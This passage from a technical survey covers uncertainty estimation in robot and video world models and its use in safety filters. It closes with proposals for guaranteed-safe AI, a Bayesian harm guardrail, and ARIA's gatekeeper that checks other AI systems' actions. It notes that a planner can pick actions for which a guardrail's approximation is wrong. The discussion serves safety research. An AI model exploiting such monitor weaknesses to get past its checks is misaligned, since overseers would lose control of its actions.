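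A phantom grasp is a possible state that doesn't follow from the action. The gripper could have held the fruit if it had closed two centimetres further to the left, so the predicted image is a valid next state. Alrasheed and colleagues say that their approach assumes hallucinations lie outside the set of valid states, and that no corrector could distinguish a valid alternative future from the true one. They tested only deterministic environments and left random ones to future work.

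### When every sample agrees

Suppose a planner generates ten videos of the missed grasp from WorldOracle, and all ten show the gripper holding the fruit. The outcomes have zero entropy. Variance across seeds will be low, and the denoising may settle quickly. The tokenizer was trained on many examples of grippers holding fruit, so re-encoding should change the picture little, and MEND has no impossible state to detect. Every signal in this section could therefore indicate high confidence.

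Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy is meant to detect only wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. It doesn't help when a model has learned the wrong answer and repeats it.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in language models. An error counted as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's main, wrong answer. Semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer above a right one 82% to 92% of the time when the errors varied between samples, but only 36% to 54% of the time when they were self-consistent, which is no better than guessing. The definition of self-consistency almost guarantees this result. The paper also found an effect of scale that the definition doesn't imply. In the Qwen and Llama families (1 to 72 billion parameters), larger models made far fewer inconsistent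 errors, while the number of self-consistent ones stayed level or rose slightly. Sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

A model can be confidently wrong even on questions it can answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that 10% to 40% of hallucinations on such questions were above the certainty threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%, across several models, prompts and measures of certainty.

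In robot world models, consistent errors are often false predictions of success. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a case in which the instructions said the robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the predicted video showed a successful lift with no visible flaw. The paper attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeed, so the model generates the usual ending.

*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) measured how common this is in Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts both a video and a value for how well the task will go. On 231 real failures that the model had not trained on, the released version generated a video of success 58.0% of the time and a value estimate that was too optimistic 71.4% of the time. For 49 failures caused by a tilted wrist, a baseline version showed success in every case. The test didn't generate many videos of each failure, but the result is still evidence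 about agreement among samples. A model that showed success in only 90% of its samples would show it in all 49 cases less than 1% of the time, so ten samples of one of these grasps would probably nearly all show success.

Training on more failures helps, which supports Hansen and Wang's view, but it doesn't remove the problem. A repaired model, CureWM, reduced optimistic values for the wrist-tilt failures from 93.9% to 24.5%, but its videos still showed success in 81.6% of them. *DreamTrue* (2026) also trained a world model on what would have happened under different actions. In three simulated two-armed tasks, this cut the average error in a policy's predicted success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, mainly because the baseline had generated false successes after failed grasps.

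Another option is to check the output with a different model. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. These models come from different companies and differ more than the near-identical networks whose shared errors limit an ensemble. Adding a second model's internal features to a trained error detector raised its success on self-consistent errors from 75–86% to 81–93%. World models may benefit less, because any developer's robot recordings mostly show successes, and *MiraBench* reports that world models are systematically optimistic.

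A planner can also search for failures instead of waiting for them to appear at random. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video world model towards pessimistic futures while keeping the robot's actions the same. The steered model predicted failure for some attempts that had succeeded. The paper argues that these may have been risky attempts that happened to work, and that those that still succeed under steering are better training examples. Steering could expose a dropped pear that ten ordinary samples miss, if the model can generate one at all. But steering changes how often failures appear, so the planner can't use their frequency to estimate the probability of failure.

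## Using uncertainty in planning and in safety guarantees

A benchmark measures a world model's errors on actions chosen beforehand, whereas a planner chooses its own actions by comparing the model's rollouts. When a bad plan ranks best, it is usually because the model is wrong about it, so a thorough search tends to find the model's errors.

Suppose the model wrongly rates 1% of bad plans as excellent. A search over 1,000 bad plans will include ten of these mistakes on average, and at least one with probability $1-0.99^{1000}$, or 99.996%. If the search also includes ten good plans and the model rates them all as excellent, about half of the top-rated plans will be bad.

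A calibration test can miss this. If an engineer tests the same model on 500 good and 500 bad plans from old recordings, it will rate about 505 as excellent, and only five of those will fail. A plan rated excellent therefore appears to have a 99% chance of success. In the planner's search, its chance is about 50%, because good plans are much rarer there.

Errors that average out to zero also cause trouble when a planner picks the plan with the highest estimate. Suppose 100 plans each have a 50% chance of success, and the model's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will typically be about 75%. With 1,000 plans it will be about 82%, although every plan still has a 50% chance. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named this the optimizer's curse in 2006, recommended moving each estimate towards the average for such plans,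 and moving noisier estimates further. This works if we know how good plans usually are and how large the errors usually are, but both are hard to estimate for a video model in a new kitchen.

Prediction sets have the same weakness. If each disc around a pear's predicted position has a 10% chance of missing the pear, a planner that compares 100 plans will have about ten wrong discs to choose from. An engineer can keep the chance of any miss among the 100 plans to at most 10% by allowing each disc a miss rate of only 0.1%, which takes at least 999 recorded grasps. But this bound holds only if the planner draws its plans the way the operator did, and reweighting the recorded grasps can't correct for movements no operator made.

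### Penalties for uncertain rollouts

The simplest remedy is to subtract the uncertainty from the score. If $r$ is the predicted reward and $u$ the uncertainty, the planner maximises

$$r-\lambda u$$

Suppose a planner scores each plan as its predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times its uncertainty. One plan has a predicted reward of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.4, and another has a predicted reward of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.05. With $\lambda=1$ the scores are 0.50 and 0.70, so the planner picks the second plan. With $\lambda=0.2$ they are 0.82 and 0.74, so it picks the first. The engineer has to choose $\lambda$, and in this example the planner's choice changes at about $\lambda=0.43$.

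Tianhe Yu and colleagues proved in 2020 that such a penalty can make the predicted total reward a lower bound on the real one. The proof requires $u$ to be at least as large as the model's error everywhere. In their experiments they used the spread predicted by an ensemble, which isn't guaranteed to be that large.

Chenhao Li, Andreas Krause and Marco Hutter (2025) applied the idea to real walking robots with their uncertainty-aware robotic world model, a small recurrent network that predicts the robot's joint and body movements instead of video. Several output layers share the recurrent part, and their disagreement reduces the reward. The policy learned from existing recordings and rollouts in the model, then controlled physical robots. This is good evidence that penalties can work outside simulation, although the disagreement misses the same kinds of error as in other ensembles that share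 most of a network.

A penalty also lets a high enough reward outweigh any amount of uncertainty. A fixed limit on uncertainty is often better for a robot that might knock a glass off a table.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) sets such a limit using both ensembles and conformal prediction. A safety filter leaves the robot's normal policy alone until an action looks dangerous, then replaces that action with a safer one. The paper's filter uses a small version of the DreamerV3 world model, with a latent of 1,536 numbers and probably tens of millions of parameters.

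The first demonstration of the problem used a simulated car whose world model was trained without any examples of the car entering a certain forbidden region. When a planned path led into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump instantly to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relied on this prediction would approve the path. As with the phantom grasp, the predicted state is possible but doesn't follow from the action, so the filter has to take the action into account.

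It works like this:

1. Five separate networks learn to predict the next latent from the present latent and the action. The world model itself stays fixed.
2. The uncertainty is the amount by which their predictions disagree, relative to the randomness each of them expects.
3. For each of 100 held-out trajectories, the engineer finds the level of disagreement that 95% of its steps stay below. The 96th smallest of these levels becomes the threshold.
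4. A predicted step counts as a failure if a classifier recognises a known failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold.
5. Reinforcement learning inside the world model works out which states still allow the robot to avoid both.

For the last step, let $\ell(z)$ be a safety margin that is negative for a failure. The value of a state is the worst margin along the best path from it:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

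Here $z'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. If the present margin is 0.8 but even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.2, the present state also has a value of −0.2, so the filter should have intervened earlier.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the outcomes from 1,000 starting positions.

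| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and high variance of the ensemble's average predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Known failures and high disagreement relative to expected randomness | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Adding the uncertainty limit cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary filter. The robot in the third row had slightly fewer failures but often didn't finish. Two methods that make the learned values pessimistic without measuring uncertainty had failure rates of 33% and 41%, so general caution was not enough.

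The conformal guarantee is much narrower than these results suggest. Under it, at least 95% of new trajectories like the recorded ones will stay below the threshold for at least 95% of their steps. This limits false alarms but not the number of dangerous predictions the filter misses, because the calibration data contain only familiar situations. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies to this one component and not to the safety of the whole system, and that the model may still predict a familiar transition wrongly.

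When even the backup action produces too much disagreement, the robot stops and asks for help. In a game of Jenga with a real robot arm, changing the colour of one block didn't make it stop, but drastically altering the scene did. Stopping is usually safe for a robot on a table, but it may not be for a car on a motorway.

The design would need changes to work with a large video model. Judging by the layer sizes, each of the five networks has about 30 million weights, and that number grows with the square of the latent's size. For an input of 57,600 numbers, the same design would need about 40 billion weights per network. An engineer could compress the latent first, but this might discard the detail that matters.

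### Preparing for the worst plausible outcome

The filter above assumes an average outcome wherever the ensemble agrees. This is a poor assumption when a robot serves a fried egg from a spatula, because the same movement may slide the egg onto the plate or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, the robot instead prepares for the worst plausible outcome.

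The method trains two networks against each other. One chooses the robot's actions. The other changes the world model's predictions to make those actions fail, but it is penalized if the changed prediction moves too far from the original or stops resembling the latents of real scenes. Conformal prediction sets the thresholds for both penalties, using the largest score in each held-out trajectory.

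The method's results depend heavily on these limits. In a test with a simulated car, it classified 7% of unsafe states as safe and 2% of safe states as unsafe. Halving the permitted distance raised the share of unsafe states classified as safe to 27%, and doubling it raised the share of safe states classified as unsafe to 73%. In a task where a robot arm had to slide one block onto another, removing the requirement to resemble real scenes left the robot with no successes, because the method could always generate an unrealistic failure.

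With a real arm and three spatula surfaces, the filter cut the failure rate in the egg task from 44% to 13%. The results were less favorable in another simulated test, in which the researchers replayed 100 successful human demonstrations of the block task under 20 combinations of weight, friction and bounce. The filter reduced failures from 47% to 11%, but success barely changed, from 33% to 34%. Most of the avoided failures became unfinished attempts, which is an improvement if a fall is harmful but doesn't help the robot stack the blocks.

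The guarantee again depends on exchangeable trajectories, an assumption that is harder to satisfy here because the method searches for unusual futures. The paper acknowledges that coverage may weaken as the search moves away from the calibration data. The penalties are also soft, so the adversary can exceed its limits when the gain in its objective outweighs the penalty.

The world models in these tests have latents of about 1,000 numbers, and each learned one task. They also output an explicit probability distribution over the next latent, which the adversary needs. Diffusion video models don't, so the method can't use them directly.

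### A tube around the plan

*Pixels to Proofs* comes closest to guaranteeing what the robot will do. Its world model is tiny, with roughly six million weights across the image encoder and the network that predicts movement, and a latent state of 10 to 24 numbers in the safety tests.

Conformal prediction first gives a region that should contain the model's error at each step. The planner then calculates a tube around its plan, the set of all states the system could reach if every error stays within its region. It chooses corrections along with the plan, so that each step compensates for deviation at the previous one and the tube grows more slowly. The whole tube must lie within both the region that a classifier labels safe and the range of familiar latents.

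The theorem states that the real system stays in the tube with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the planning horizon. The proof uses a union bound over the steps. The main assumption is that the errors during control are exchangeable with those from the expert demonstrations. Keeping to familiar latents should make this somewhat more plausible. The theorem also treats the dynamics as linear near the plan, and the safety of the tube depends on the classifier being right.

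In simulation, the method kept a robot's gripper below a height limit while carrying a cube in 33 of 35 trials. The same planner without tubes did so in fewer than a third of its trials. With a rope held between two arms, the method avoided an obstacle in all 35 trials and reached the goal in 31.

The conformal bounds for the rope have a permitted error rate of 40%, so the theorem guarantees at most 60% safety. The 35 trials without a collision are stronger evidence of safety, at least for similar starts and goals, because a true collision rate above about 8% would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

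The robot plans only five or ten steps ahead and replans at every step, so the theorem covers each short plan separately, not a complete episode of up to 100 steps. The researchers also tested a harder task, pushing a T-shaped block, which needed a latent of 144 numbers. The planner succeeded about half the time, but they ran this task only without safety constraints.

### Searching a large video model for failures

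*StressDream* works with much larger models, including Ctrl-World, the 1.5-billion-parameter robot model from the WorldOracle tests, and the driving model Vista. A diffusion model's video depends only on its starting noise if everything else is fixed, so the method adjusts the noise until the video shows a failure that an engineer has described, such as coffee beans spilling. A vision-language model rates how well each video matches the description, and the gradient of that rating shows how to change the noise.

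Careless changes to the noise produce nonsense, so the method also keeps the altered noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise. In a toy driving problem with known probabilities, this constraint prevented many imaginary crashes on safe routes. The search also can't produce events far outside the model's training data. A version of Vista trained without collisions could barely generate one, even when steered towards it.

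On 100 recorded robot failures, the search produced a video of failure 94% of the time, compared with 54% for the best of an equal number of random samples. But the test included no successful attempts, so a method that generated a failure video for every plan would have scored 100%. More reassuringly, when the researchers used the search to find risky demonstrations and gave them a tenth of the normal weight in training, the policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

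The method has no formal guarantee. It assumes that noise which looks ordinary leads to a plausible future, but its test for ordinary noise is weak. Ctrl-World's noise contains 57,600 numbers and normally has a length of about 240. Moving it five standard deviations in a single direction adds only about 0.05 to that length, well within the tolerance of 3, yet random noise goes that far in a given direction only about once in 3.5 million draws. The search may therefore reject a good plan because of a future that almost never happens.

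Computation time is another limit. One search with Vista takes about 30 minutes on an H100 graphics processor, so checking 100 plans would take 50 hours. That speed is acceptable for choosing training data or testing a policy overnight, but too slow for a robot choosing its next action.

### World models in AI safety proposals

Some researchers want to use world models to guarantee the safety of AI systems far more capable than these robots. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a framework with three parts:

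- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

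For a kitchen robot, the specification might allow a one-in-a-million chance per hour of knocking a glass off the table. The verifier would have to show that the robot stays within that limit in every future the world model allows, whereas testing samples only some futures and can miss a failure. But if the world model does not represent wet fruit, a wet pear can still slip and hit the glass even though the proof is valid.

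Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank world models by how much assurance they offer. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, as do models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. Whatever their image quality, Cosmos 3 and the other video models would belong near the bottom.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) addresses the case where nobody knows which world model is right. It uses a posterior over hypotheses, like the one in Bengio's Scientist AI proposal. Before each action, a guardrail would calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm and block the action if it is too high.

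In the earlier example of two hypotheses about wet fruit, the posterior probabilities were 0.43 for A and 0.57 for B. The robot drops a wet pear with probability 0.4 under A and 0.7 under B, so the average forecast is 0.57, which is too low if B is true. The guardrail instead uses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm, which favours hypotheses that are both plausible and pessimistic. The products are 0.17 for A and 0.40 for B, so it uses B's figure of 0.7.

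The reason this works takes one line. Write $h(\tau)$ for the probability of harm under hypothesis $\tau$, $\tau^*$ for the true hypothesis and $\tilde\tau$ for the one the guardrail selects. Because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product,

$$h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;h(\tau^*)\,\frac{p(\tau^*\mid D)}{p(\tilde\tau\mid D)}$$

Once the true hypothesis has the highest posterior probability, the fraction is at least 1 and the guardrail's figure is at least the true risk. The true hypothesis reaches that position after enough independent observations from the same source, provided the other hypotheses make different predictions.

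A robot that chooses its own actions doesn't produce such observations, and its data may never show which hypothesis is true. The weaker result for this case is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. The guardrail can then use the highest risk estimate from any hypothesis at or above that level. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 1/1,000 and $\delta$ is 5%, the level is 0.00005, and at most 20,000 hypotheses can reach it at any one time.

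This bound has an advantage over conformal prediction because it holds for every possible action at once, including the one a planner picks because it looks best. It relies on the true hypothesis being among those the guardrail considers, which doesn't depend on the action. In principle, this solves the optimizer's curse.

In practice, the assumptions are demanding:

- The true hypothesis must be among the candidates and have a prior above zero. If wet pears slip for a reason that no hypothesis mentions, the bound can be too low.
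- The guardrail must calculate the posterior correctly and find the most pessimistic hypothesis. A neural network would only approximate both, and a planner could then find actions for which the approximation is wrong.
- Somebody has to define harm precisely enough for each hypothesis to give it a probability.
- The prior of the true hypothesis must not be too small. If it takes 100 bits to write down, its prior might be $2^{-100}$, and the level falls to about $4\times10^{-32}$. Almost any action could look dangerous under some hypothesis that unlikely.

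Bengio and colleagues list several of these difficulties as open problems, and their experiments use a toy gambling problem in which some choices cause an explosion. The paper shows how useful a trustworthy posterior would be, but it leaves open how to obtain one for an environment as complicated as a kitchen.

### Closed domains and open ones

Critics such as Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubt that anyone can build a world model good enough for such guarantees outside a few well-understood domains. A proof about a computer program can be complete because the rules of the programming language are known, but a proof about the physical world depends on an accurate description of it. Nobody has a detailed enough description of living things or people. Even a perfect set of equations would need accurate measurements of the present state. Dickson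 therefore expects guarantees at best for rough approximations over short periods.

The results for robots support much of this argument. The closest thing to a proof about a learned world model covers five or ten steps, with a latent of at most 24 numbers. It also assumes that the errors are exchangeable, which nobody can verify in advance.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to such criticisms in 2025 that proponents don't claim a guarantee would be absolute, or that one model must describe everything. A separate model for each use could be enough, and AI systems could do much of the writing and checking. The model can also be deliberately cautious, for example by allowing for every plausible amount of friction instead of predicting how slippery a pear is. If observations fall outside what the model allows, the system can switch to a simple backup controller,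 much as Seo's robot stops.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted this approach in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The original 2024 plan had a budget of £59 million. It called for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use explicit world models and proofs to check the actions of other AI systems in particular applications, such as balancing an electricity grid. A grid is a favourable case because engineers know the equations for power flow and have sensors throughout the network.

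The proponents' reply is convincing for specifications that depend only on the well-understood part of a system. Proving that a robot's arm never moves faster than 25 centimetres a second near a person requires a model of the motors and a reliable way to detect people, but not a prediction of how the pear will move. Proving that the glass will stay on the table, however, requires a model of everything that could touch it. A cautious model may make that proof possible too, but if it allows for every pear slipping in every direction, the only plan that can be proved safe may be one that doesn't move the fruit.
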